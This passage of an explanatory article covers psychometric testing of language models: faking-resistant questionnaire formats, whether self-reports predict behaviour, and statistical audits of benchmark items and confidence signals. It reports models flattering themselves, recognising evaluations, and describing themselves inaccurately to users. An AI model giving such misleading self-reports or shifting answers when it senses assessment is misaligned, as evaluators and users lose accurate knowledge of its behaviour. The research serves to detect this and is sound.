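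Hiding the purpose of a survey is harder with models than with people. Social scientists often use vignettes, short descriptions of invented people that vary several attributes at once, so that respondents don't notice which attribute the study is about. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four sets of vignettes to eleven models and to about 500 people per set. The human respondents showed familiar prejudices, such as keeping more distance from Muslims. Some models reversed these prejudices and rated people from Syria well above people from Poland. The models still showed negative biases toward marginalized groups in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming a group in the vignette triggers socially desirable behavior the models learned in training.

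Models sometimes comment on being assessed. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character written to be wary of exploitation described the questions as a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Such remarks became more frequent over one long conversation, and later runs gave each item a fresh session. This stops clues from building up, but a single item such as "has a forgiving nature" can still reveal what a questionnaire measures.

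### Choosing between equally desirable statements

The third test makes the admirable answer unavailable. If a respondent has to choose between "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", neither choice looks better than the other. Okada and colleagues built a questionnaire of 30 such pairs in three steps:

1. **Rate the statements.** They took 98 public-domain personality statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate them 30 times for how desirable they are in an adult, from 1 to 9. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated 0.95 with human ones.
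2. **Set the constraints.** Each pair had to combine two different traits, and no statement could appear twice. Each trait had to appear in 12 pairs, and each combination of traits in three.
3. **Choose the pairs.** An optimization program made the largest gap in desirability within any pair as small as possible, then minimized the sum of the squared gaps.

The largest remaining gap within a pair was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03. For example, "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) was paired with "Dislike myself" (1.02). The models answered on a seven-point scale that ran from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

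Simply counting which trait's statements a respondent prefers would not work. The counts always add up to the same total, so nobody could score high on everything, and comparisons between respondents would be misleading. Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian item response model instead. It gives each statement *j* a hidden utility for respondent *i*, which depends on the trait *t*(*j*) that the statement measures:

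$$\mu_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_{i,t(j)}$$

The discrimination *a* is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the utilities of the right and left statements:

$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{answer} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa_{k-1})}}$$

The thresholds κ mark the boundaries between neighboring points on the answer scale. Suppose a persona has an agreeableness of 1 and a neuroticism of 0.5, and the discriminations are 1 for "Respect others" (left) and −1 for "Remain calm under pressure" (right). The utilities are 1 and −0.5, so η is −1.06. If the threshold for favoring the right statement is 0.5, the persona favors it with probability 0.17. If a wish to look good adds 2 to both utilities, they become 3 and 1.5 and η doesn't change, whereas on a rating scale both ratings would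 go up.

With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. Shifts shrank most in the models that had shifted most on the rating scale, though some models still shifted noticeably. However, matched pairs tended to measure the personas' traits less accurately. Okada and colleagues correlated the trait scores they had written into each persona with the scores they estimated from its honest answers. Rating scales often gave the higher correlation, but most correlations for matched pairs were still at least 0.50, which the researchers treat as acceptable.

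Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Another limitation is that both statements in each pair describe either the admirable ends of their traits or the unflattering ends. If every statement discriminated equally well, a persona that was better than average by the same amount on all five traits would answer like an average one. Losing the persona's average level across the five traits would limit the correlation to about 0.74 even without noise, among personas with the trait correlations that Okada and colleagues used. Unequal discriminations allow the statistical model to recover some of this information.

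The format therefore hides all-round virtue, real or faked, and the format itself causes part of the drop from 45 significant shifts to 4. Okada and colleagues recommend rating scales when the aim is to reproduce a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when a model has a reason to look good, as in a safety audit. They also warn that desirability depends on culture, so evaluators should rate the statements again for each new setting.

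### Do the answers predict behavior?

Okada and colleagues compared the models' scores with the persona descriptions, which does not test whether the scores predict anything else the models do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary self-reports from 12 models with their performance on tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving a model an agreeable persona raised its agreeableness score but had no significant effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

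This test might be unfair because human personality traits may be the wrong concepts for language models, and because they predict behavior only weakly even in people. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior in people rarely exceeds 0.20.

Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire that addresses the first concern, because its items are about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Its five scales all had an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

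| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, urges caution) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
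| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noisy ratings alone do not explain the low average in the first column. The guardedness rating has a reliability of 0.62, so it could correlate with a perfect self-report at up to about 0.79 (the square root of 0.62), but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

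Verbosity had the highest correlation, but its 95% confidence interval was −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words in a model's replies (0.12). With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. The average correlation is more informative because the upper limit of its confidence interval is 0.18.

The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about using language models as judges. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have found a respectable correlation of 0.53, whereas the correlation with human judges was 0.18. The evidence for this difference is a single uncorrected significance test (*p* = 0.04), so it needs replication.

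Self-reports and behaviour can still differ when the behavioural test is written from the questionnaire's own statements. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on four traits this way, and the self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked.

### Traits that hold together only on questionnaires

Researchers often treat high internal consistency as evidence that a model has stable traits. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this consistency also appears when models reply to users. They gave eight open-weight models standard questionnaires on values and personality, then measured how likely each model was to produce certain replies to 104 real requests for help or advice.

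Each request came with five prepared replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires. A reply counted toward a trait if these ratings correlated at least 0.30 with people's questionnaire scores for that trait. A model's score for a trait was the average log-probability it assigned to the replies that counted toward that trait. Song and colleagues averaged within each request first and then across requests, so a request with several such replies had no extra weight.

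Two questionnaires on the same values ranked those values similarly within a model, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Their correlation with the reply probabilities was only about 0.3. For personality, the correlations were 0.77 between questionnaires and 0.26 or 0.11 with the reply probabilities.

Song and colleagues measured consistency with eta-squared, the share of the variance between item scores that depends on which trait the items measure. If two items for one trait score 5 and 4, and two for another score 2 and 1, eta-squared is 0.9. It averaged 0.49 on the personality questionnaire, compared with 0.09 for random labels, and was 0.53 on the values questionnaire, compared with 0.23 for random labels. Eta-squared for the reply probabilities was no higher than chance.

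This might only mean that the replies are poor measures of the traits. The probability of a reply also depends on its exact wording, which could hide the effect of a trait. But when Song and colleagues scored the same replies with people's ratings, the value labels explained 8.4% of the variance, compared with 2.3% by chance. That structure is weak, but the models' probabilities showed even less. The replies were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show what the models would write freely.

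The wording of the questionnaires explains part of the consistency. Models could usually identify the trait that a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never do so for the replies. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eta-squared fell in all eight models on the personality questionnaire, from 0.49 to 0.24 overall. On the values questionnaire it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant.

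Socially desirable responding would also produce high alpha and item-rest correlations. A model that recognizes "forgiving" as a virtue and "quarrelsome" as a fault can answer every agreeableness item consistently, however it behaves when a user asks for advice about a quarrel. These statistics are therefore weak evidence of a trait, even after balanced keying has removed acquiescence.

### Better questions, and what they reveal

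*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do something, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, instead of asking about their personality. It then compared their predictions with measured rates in nine evaluations. This comparison could show directly whether the models flattered themselves, without a change of instructions. On average, the models' reports understated the measured rates by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking about "you" instead of "capable AI agents in general" lowered the reported rates of harmful behavior by 0.15.

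The models also predicted poorly in which situations they would behave worse, with an average correlation of 0.04. Asking them which of two situations would produce more of the behavior raised this to 0.22. This is some evidence that comparisons help, as they do in matched pairs, though Blandfort and Pawar did not match the options for desirability. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation for direct predictions to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI agents in general gave 0.28. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave more than knowledge of themselves.

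Kocielnik and colleagues got better results by asking about a specific behavior, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game. They tested 11 models, correlating each model's answers with its behavior across runs with different settings. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, within the range found for people. The highest correlations for Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07.

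However, a model that has just stated an intention can read it while doing the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the link between stated intention and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and remained mainly for implicit bias. Even in the same conversation, the correlation for implicit bias was −0.59, meaning that a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. An evaluator could use this correlation to predict behaviour, but only if they already knew it was negative.

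### The case for measuring self-description

Contreras offers the 25-model questionnaire as a way to study how training shapes a model's description of itself, and does not recommend it for predicting behavior. On this view, the scores can be meaningful even if they correlate weakly with behavior. Users ask chatbots what they are like, and a model that describes itself as open to any request but often refuses requests misleads those users. Detecting this requires measuring both the description and the behavior.

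Questionnaires detect changes in self-description. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than base models and about 1 standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Song and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions and found that scores for prosocial values rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 cases on the questionnaires, but in only 7 of 12 when measured by reply probabilities.

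This defense works only if a model describes itself similarly across question formats. Contreras also wrote scenario items for the same behaviors as the direct statements, asking the model to choose among four courses of action. The 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

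## Checking whether benchmark items discriminate between models

Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) have answer keys, unlike personality questionnaires, so an evaluator can check whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. But where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error.

Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 questions have the wrong answer in the key. A strong model answers all 25 correctly and confidently. It makes 25 errors on the other 475 questions and is confident on 10 of them, so its true L rate (the share of errors on which it stays confident) is 0.40. The faulty key raises its count to 50 errors, 35 of them confident, for an L rate of 0.70. A weaker model with 200 real errors and the same true L rate would rise to 0.47 at most. Wrong keys therefore distort the scores of the most accurate models most, and evaluators should audit the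 questions before they screen any model's answers.

Flawed questions also change rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after researchers revised the faulty questions.

### Six models and one question

The simplest check is the item-rest correlation, with models as the respondents. The table shows this correlation for different patterns of right (1) and wrong (0) answers to one question, given by six hypothetical models that score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the rest of the benchmark.

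| Who answers correctly | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Only the bottom three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| A mixture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| All but the best model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.65 |
| All six | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undefined |

Truong and colleagues explain why the value should be positive. Ranking models by their total score assumes that the total captures everything the answers reveal about ability. From this assumption they derive the Rasch model, in which the probability *P* of a correct answer rises with ability θ on every question. If answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the covariance between any two questions *j* and *k* comes only from differences in ability:

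$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta),\, P_k(\theta)\big) \geq 0$$

If two questions measure the same ability θ, their covariance can't be negative, because the probability of answering each correctly rises with θ. A clearly negative correlation is therefore evidence that a question is flawed or that the benchmark measures more than one ability. If the two questions depend on different skills, their covariance has the same sign as the correlation between those skills across models, so it is negative only if models that are better at one skill tend to be worse at the other.

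### What a low or negative value can mean

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four ways a question can be bad: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a mismatch with the skill the test is meant to measure. The correlation can also be low when nothing is wrong with the question.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | What to check |
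|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or faulty grading | Strong models agree on an answer that counts as wrong | Solve the question again and read the raw replies |
| Ambiguity | Strong models split between two answers | Whether both answers are defensible |
| Saturation | Nearly every model passes, so one slip decides the value | The share of models that pass |
| A different skill | The question correlates with a few others but not with the total | Correlations within topics |
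| Too few models | Values swing widely by chance | The size of the panel |
| Models that are too similar | Many respondents, little independent information | Results without one developer's models |

Six models are far too few for a real audit. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six pass a question, so if three random models passed each question on a 1,000-question benchmark, about 50 questions would have a discrimination of 0.88 and another 50 would have −0.88. Adding near-copies of the same models or repeating runs would not help.

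A question that measures a different skill from the others in its topic may still be worth keeping. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 models 1,100 medical questions, 100 on each of 11 topics. They dropped questions that had a weak or negative relationship with the main factor in their topic. This left 55 to 69 questions in most topics, but only 31 in communication skills. The 69 dropped communication questions may be bad, or communication may involve several skills that aren't closely correlated. In the second case, dropping them makes the score more consistent but narrows what it covers.

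A high correlation can also mislead. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, examines a test of simple deduction with questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of. The paper groups the questions by which models pass them, and the groups follow the correct answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fall into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fall into another. Models seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name, which is a response style. Questions with the same answer would correlate well even if none of them measured deduction.

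### How well simple statistics find flawed questions

The same paper computes item-rest correlations for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 66 models from before November 2023. It sorts the models into six equal groups by their score on the other questions and plots how many in each group answer a question correctly. Question 496 has a correlation of 0.84, and its pass rate generally rises from the weakest group to the strongest. Questions 55 and 374 have correlations near or below zero, and some models that do well on the rest of the test do worse on these two.

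MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with more answer options and expert review. It had a smaller share of poorly discriminating questions than MMLU when tested on 72 models from after June 2024. Part of this improvement could come from using different models for the two benchmarks, though the improvement held within most bands of difficulty. Some MMLU-Pro questions still discriminated poorly, and many had become easy.

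These estimates were fairly stable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeatedly drew 72 models from an enlarged pool of 122, and the new discrimination values correlated 0.97 on average with the original ones. When one developer at a time was left out, the values correlated 0.997 on average with those from the full pool, so no single developer was responsible for the pattern. However, models from different developers could still share training data and make the same mistakes.

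Difficulty alone is a poor indicator of a wrong answer key. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier re-annotation, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%). The flagged questions had an average difficulty of 1.86 on the item response scale, compared with −0.10 for the rest. An evaluator who saw only these difficulties might keep the flagged questions as a useful challenge for strong models. Discrimination helps to distinguish hard questions with correct keys from questions with wrong keys, because strong models tend to pass the first kind and fail the second.

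Hardy and colleagues measured how well various statistics rank flawed questions above sound ones. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen flawed question looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Statistic | High-school math | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects | Tests taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-rest correlation | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
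| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The paper introduces the last statistic. For each pair of questions, it finds the non-decreasing curve that best predicts one result from the other, calculates the share of variance the curve explains, and gives that share the sign of the association. A question's score is the average over all its pairs. This statistic did much better than the item-rest correlation on high-school math, but the two were nearly equal on GSM8K and MMLU. The results for people come from two short tests, one of which had only one flawed item.

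Truong and colleagues used three related statistics to choose questions from nine benchmarks for expert review. In the best case, 84% of the questions they flagged had evident flaws. They also tested the method on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. Many of these ranked near the top of the list and fewer ranked further down, but none of the statistics identified all 88.

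### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) built a more specialized detector and tested it on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks require choosing the best of several responses to a user, and the other three contain factual or mathematical questions. The panel had 114 models from 2023 to 2026, and no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

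Their method uses the four-parameter model, which adds a floor *c* and a ceiling *d* to the two-parameter curve:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A very weak model matches the answer key with probability *c*, perhaps 0.25 on a question with four options. A very strong model matches it with probability *d*, which should be close to 1 if the key is right but falls toward 0 if the key is wrong, because strong models find the real answer instead.

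The detector works in four steps:

1. **Remove items that cannot be fitted usefully.** Land and Bikel dropped 137 items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. This left 19,164.
2. **Estimate each model's ability.** They used only the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. This keeps most wrong keys from distorting the ability scale.
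3. **Fit two curves to every item.** With the abilities fixed, they fitted one curve with the ceiling forced to 1 and another with it forced to 0.
4. **Compare the fits.** The score is the difference in average log-likelihood per model:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

A positive score means that the falling curve fits better and the key may be wrong. If only the bottom three of the earlier six models match the key, a steep falling curve predicts every result almost perfectly, and its log-likelihood is close to 0. A curve that cannot fall does best by predicting 0.5 for every model, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is therefore about +0.69. If only the top three match the key, it is about −0.69. Real items separate the models less cleanly. One programming item scored 0.385 because the response marked as better returned one number where the task asked for two.

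Ranking items directly by their fitted ceiling is simpler but works less well. Of the 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, so many items were practically tied. The fitting procedure can also return a poor solution. It gave one mislabeled item a ceiling of 0.73 even though strong models matched its answer key less often than weak models did.

The next table compares the detector with several alternatives. Precision is the share of the most suspicious items that had a wrong answer key, excluding items with no clear best answer.

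| Ranking method | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of forced ceilings | 98% | 95% |
| Share of the ten best models that reject the key | 89% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four fitted parameters | 93% | 90% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% |
| Low fitted ceiling | 95% | 87% |
| Share of all models that reject the key | 80% | 73.5% |
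| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

The fourth method is essentially the item-rest correlation, and it does as well as the new detector in the top 100, so an evaluator with time to review only the worst items gains little from the four-parameter model. The new detector is better further down the list. It gave 874 items a positive score, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items.

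Many of the errors came from older benchmarks. One GSM8K problem asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key lists 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't offer 240. An MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 meters, but the key lists 198.7, and the error carried over to JudgeBench, a later benchmark.

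Other errors came from how developers constructed the items. RM-Bench tests whether models prefer style over substance, and its hardest chat items pair a very short "better" response with a long "worse" one. Some of the short responses are useless. One only restates a programming task in a sentence, while the "worse" response contains a working program. The detector flagged 32% of the items it scored in this subset, compared with less than 1% in each of the MATH subsets.

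### Who decides that a key is wrong

Land and Bikel could not check 20,000 items by hand, so most of the labels behind these precision figures come from GPT-5.4. For each item, they gave it arguments from up to three strong models that accepted the key and up to three that chose another answer. The detector also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key, so the detector and the labels can share the same mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out errors that strong models have in common. Land and Bikel hand-reviewed nearly every item with a score above 0.05 and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when the item had no single best answer.

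GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how the method could go wrong. Land and Bikel treated all its answer keys as correct because experts had written and checked them, but the detector still flagged 6 of 165 questions. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong models converged on the same option that the key marked wrong. Either a tempting wrong answer or a wrong key can produce this pattern. If the GPQA keys are right, deleting the six questions would remove real errors from the strongest models' records. Someone who can solve the flagged questions should therefore review them before any are deleted.

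A bad key can also go undetected when every model fails the item. On 27 items, every generative model's answer differed from the key. The item-rest correlation is undefined for these items, and the detector excludes them from the start. Land and Bikel read them and judged that 22 had wrong keys and five had no clear best answer. Evaluators should list the questions that every model fails and review them separately.

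Precision in the top 100 also depended on the size of the panel. It was 97% with 57 models, almost the same as with 114, but fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

### When flawed items identify an unusual model

An evaluator who knows which keys are probably wrong can use those items to learn about the models. Reward models score responses, and developers use those scores to train other models. Land and Bikel measured how often each of six reward models agreed with the suspect keys. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with them 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

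This works much like the infrequency scales on clinical questionnaires, but careless answering doesn't explain the result here. Random answers would match the key on about half of the two-option items and a quarter of the four-option items, not 78%. The reward model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test.

Land and Bikel could not examine the training data, but they note that the developers trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which makes accidental overlap plausible. The model might also have learned the same crude rules that produced the wrong keys, such as preferring shorter responses. Its high agreement did not extend to the factual benchmarks. The result is a good reason to check for contamination, but it does not prove contamination.

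### Person-fit statistics

An infrequency scale needs a special set of items. A person-fit statistic uses the whole test instead, and measures whether a respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible given their ability. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists the detection of cheating on exams and careless answering on surveys among its uses. One of the most popular versions, *l*<sub>z</sub>, starts with the log-likelihood of the respondent's answers:

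$$l_0 = \sum_i \big[x_i \ln P_i + (1 - x_i)\ln(1 - P_i)\big] \qquad\qquad l_z = \frac{l_0 - E(l_0)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(l_0)}}$$

Here *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and *P* is the probability of a correct answer at that respondent's ability. A strongly negative value means the answers are less likely than expected for that ability.

Suppose a test has five easy questions that two models should each pass with probability 0.9, and five hard ones that they should each pass with probability 0.1. Both models get five right. The first passes all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, which gives *l*<sub>z</sub> = 1.05. The second passes three easy and two hard questions, which gives *l*<sub>z</sub> = −3.16. The second pattern is suspicious, even though the scores are equal. The second model may have memorized the two hard answers, guessed them correctly, or failed two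 easy questions because of a formatting problem. The answer keys to those two easy questions could also be wrong, which is another reason to audit items first.

Evaluators often estimate ability from the same answers they are checking. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* explains, Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that *l*<sub>z</sub> then does not follow a standard normal distribution, even for respondents who answer normally. A cutoff of −1.96 will not flag the expected 2.5% of these respondents unless the evaluator applies a correction.

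Luo and colleagues applied a person-fit statistic to their 71 models, separately for each medical topic, and treated values below −1.96 as misfits. Misfits occurred at every level of ability but were more common among weak models. Most of the weak models that had answered at least three very hard questions correctly fell below the cutoff. Luo and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to question format.

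Guessing could produce the same result, because the two-parameter curve has no floor to account for it. If the curve gives a weak model a 2% chance of success on each of ten four-option questions, it predicts 0.2 correct answers in total, but random guessing would produce 2.5 on average. A curve with a floor would be a fairer test and might flag fewer of the weak models.

They also looked for models whose accuracy rose from an easier band of questions to a harder one. CodeLlama 7B passed 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones. Its overall accuracy was 14.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Part of the problem may therefore be replies in the wrong format, which the software counted as failures. Several other reversals were smaller than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

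A cutoff that flags only negative person-fit values also misses respondents that are too predictable. In the South Korean survey study described earlier, Song and Hong had the model answer repeatedly as each of 200 invented people. The answers varied between runs only about a third as much as the human data implied. A respondent this consistent follows the expected pattern more closely than a real person would, so its person-fit value is high and it passes.

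### Discriminating among models and among people

How well a question discriminates depends on which models answer it. A question that separated the models of 2023 may be useless for today's models because they all pass it. A question can also work differently for different model families. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared models of similar overall ability from different families, using 319 Llama models as the reference group. It found notable differences on 42.9% of MMLU questions for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. An item-rest correlation computed from mostly Llama models may therefore be a poor guide to how well a question separates Yi models.

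In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 793 English reading questions from Cambridge exams whose discrimination among real learners was known. They first asked 42 models to predict each question's discrimination directly, using four different prompts. Within the same exam level, the median rank correlation between the predictions and the human values was close to zero (0.012).

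They then had the models answer the questions and calculated item-rest correlations from the results. These correlated 0.231 with the human values within each level. This is better than asking the models directly, but leaves most of the human ranking unexplained. Some of the gap may come from the dataset, which does not include the original test forms or the learners' individual answers. The models may also have seen the questions during training.

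Most of the signal came from differences between models. A pool with one set of answers per model reached 0.210, while pools made from a single model answering under the four prompts averaged −0.006. Three of those prompts told the model to answer as a learner of low, medium or high proficiency, but only 8 of the 42 models became more accurate with each increase in proficiency. Models could predict to some extent which wrong options would be popular with learners (0.315), but they could hardly predict which ones would attract weak learners more than strong ones (0.086).

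The model-based values can still help an exam developer decide which questions to review first. Reviewing the 20% of questions with the lowest values would find 41% of the questions that discriminate poorly among learners, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%. But roughly three out of four of the reviewed questions would discriminate adequately among learners, so a developer who deleted them all without testing them on learners would mostly remove good questions.

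## Screening a model's stated confidence step by step

Once the answer keys are sound, an evaluator can check whether a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. The November 2026 version of Cacioli's screen does this with one table of counts and three rates. It checks for models that keep nearly every answer, withdraw at least half of their correct answers, or are less confident in their correct answers than in their errors.

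The model states its confidence in response to a probe. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), the model answers a two-option question, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, and then keeps or withdraws its answer. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), it instead rates its confidence from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain). The screen works with both, but numeric ratings also need a cut point, and ratings at or above it count as high confidence.

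### Remove values that the model did not produce

Screening has to start by removing non-answers, because a model that declines a question has given no answer to be confident in. Suppose a model gives 400 correct answers and withdraws 40 of them, and gives 30 wrong answers and withdraws 15. The share of errors it keeps is 0.50, and the verdict is Valid. If the model also declined 70 questions, and the test software recorded each as a wrong answer that the model kept, that share would rise to 0.85 and the verdict would change to Indeterminate.

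Confidence values that the pipeline supplied also have to be excluded. The software for the atlas looked for a number after the word "Confidence", then for any other whole number from 0 to 100, and entered 50 if it found neither. It entered 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. All 980 would count as high confidence with a cut point of 50 but as low confidence with a cut point of 51. Cacioli could identify and exclude them because this model never stated a confidence of 50 itself.

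Software can also pick up the wrong number from a reply. DeepSeek-R1's output includes its reasoning, and on 82 questions the software extracted a confidence value that differed from the final one. This hardly affected the model's AUROC, which was 0.769 with the extracted values and 0.766 with the final ones.

GPT-oss-120B's confidence was missing for 59% of natural science questions and 74% of factual recall questions, so the replies left after excluding those records are not a random sample. Evaluators should report how many records they removed and why. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives credit for a correct answer even if the reply contains no confidence value, and separately reports the share of replies with a usable value.

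Grading can introduce similar errors. Software that only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply would accept "170" when the answer is "17". For free-text answers, Cacioli recommends standardizing the format before matching and having a person settle the doubtful cases.

### Build the table and calculate the rates

The remaining answers fall into four groups:

| | Correct | Wrong |
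|---|---|---|
| Kept, or high confidence | *a* | *b* |
| Withdrawn, or low confidence | *c* | *d* |

The three rates and the item sensitivity *r* all come from these counts:

$$L = \frac{b}{b+d} \qquad\qquad F_p = \frac{c}{a+c} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RBS} = F_p - (1 - L) = \frac{c}{a+c} - \frac{d}{b+d}$$

$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

*L* is the share of errors kept and *F*<sub>p</sub> the share of correct answers withdrawn, so a useful signal has a negative RBS contrast.

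The evaluator also records response dominance, the share of answers in the larger of the two rows. A value of 0.95 or more produces only a warning because a model whose confidence is perfect can reach it. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter version of the protocol, in which a signal failed without further analysis if more than 95% of the answers fell in one category.

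### Test the three rates in order

Each test has a threshold for the observed rate and a condition, called a guard, on that rate's 95% confidence interval. The guard prevents a few unusual answers from deciding the verdict.

| Order | Rate | Threshold | Guard | Minimum count | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fp rate | 0.50 or more | Lower limit above 0.40 | 10 correct answers | Blanket withdrawal |
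| 2 | L rate | 0.95 or more | Lower limit above 0.90 | 10 errors | Blanket confidence |
| 3 | RBS contrast | Above 0 | Lower limit above 0 | 10 of each | Inverted confidence |

The Fp rate depends only on correct answers, so an evaluator can establish blanket withdrawal even for a model that makes almost no errors. An earlier version of the rules required at least five answers in each of the four groups. Under that rule, an evaluator could not establish blanket confidence in the clearest cases, because a model that keeps every error has a *d* of zero.

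The results lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invalid | At least one rate reaches its threshold and meets its guard |
| Indeterminate | A rate reaches its threshold but not its guard, or the interval for the RBS contrast includes 0 |
| Valid | No rate reaches its threshold, and the whole interval for the RBS contrast is below 0 |
| Uncertifiable | There are too few errors or correct answers to calculate the rates needed, and no available rate makes the signal Invalid |

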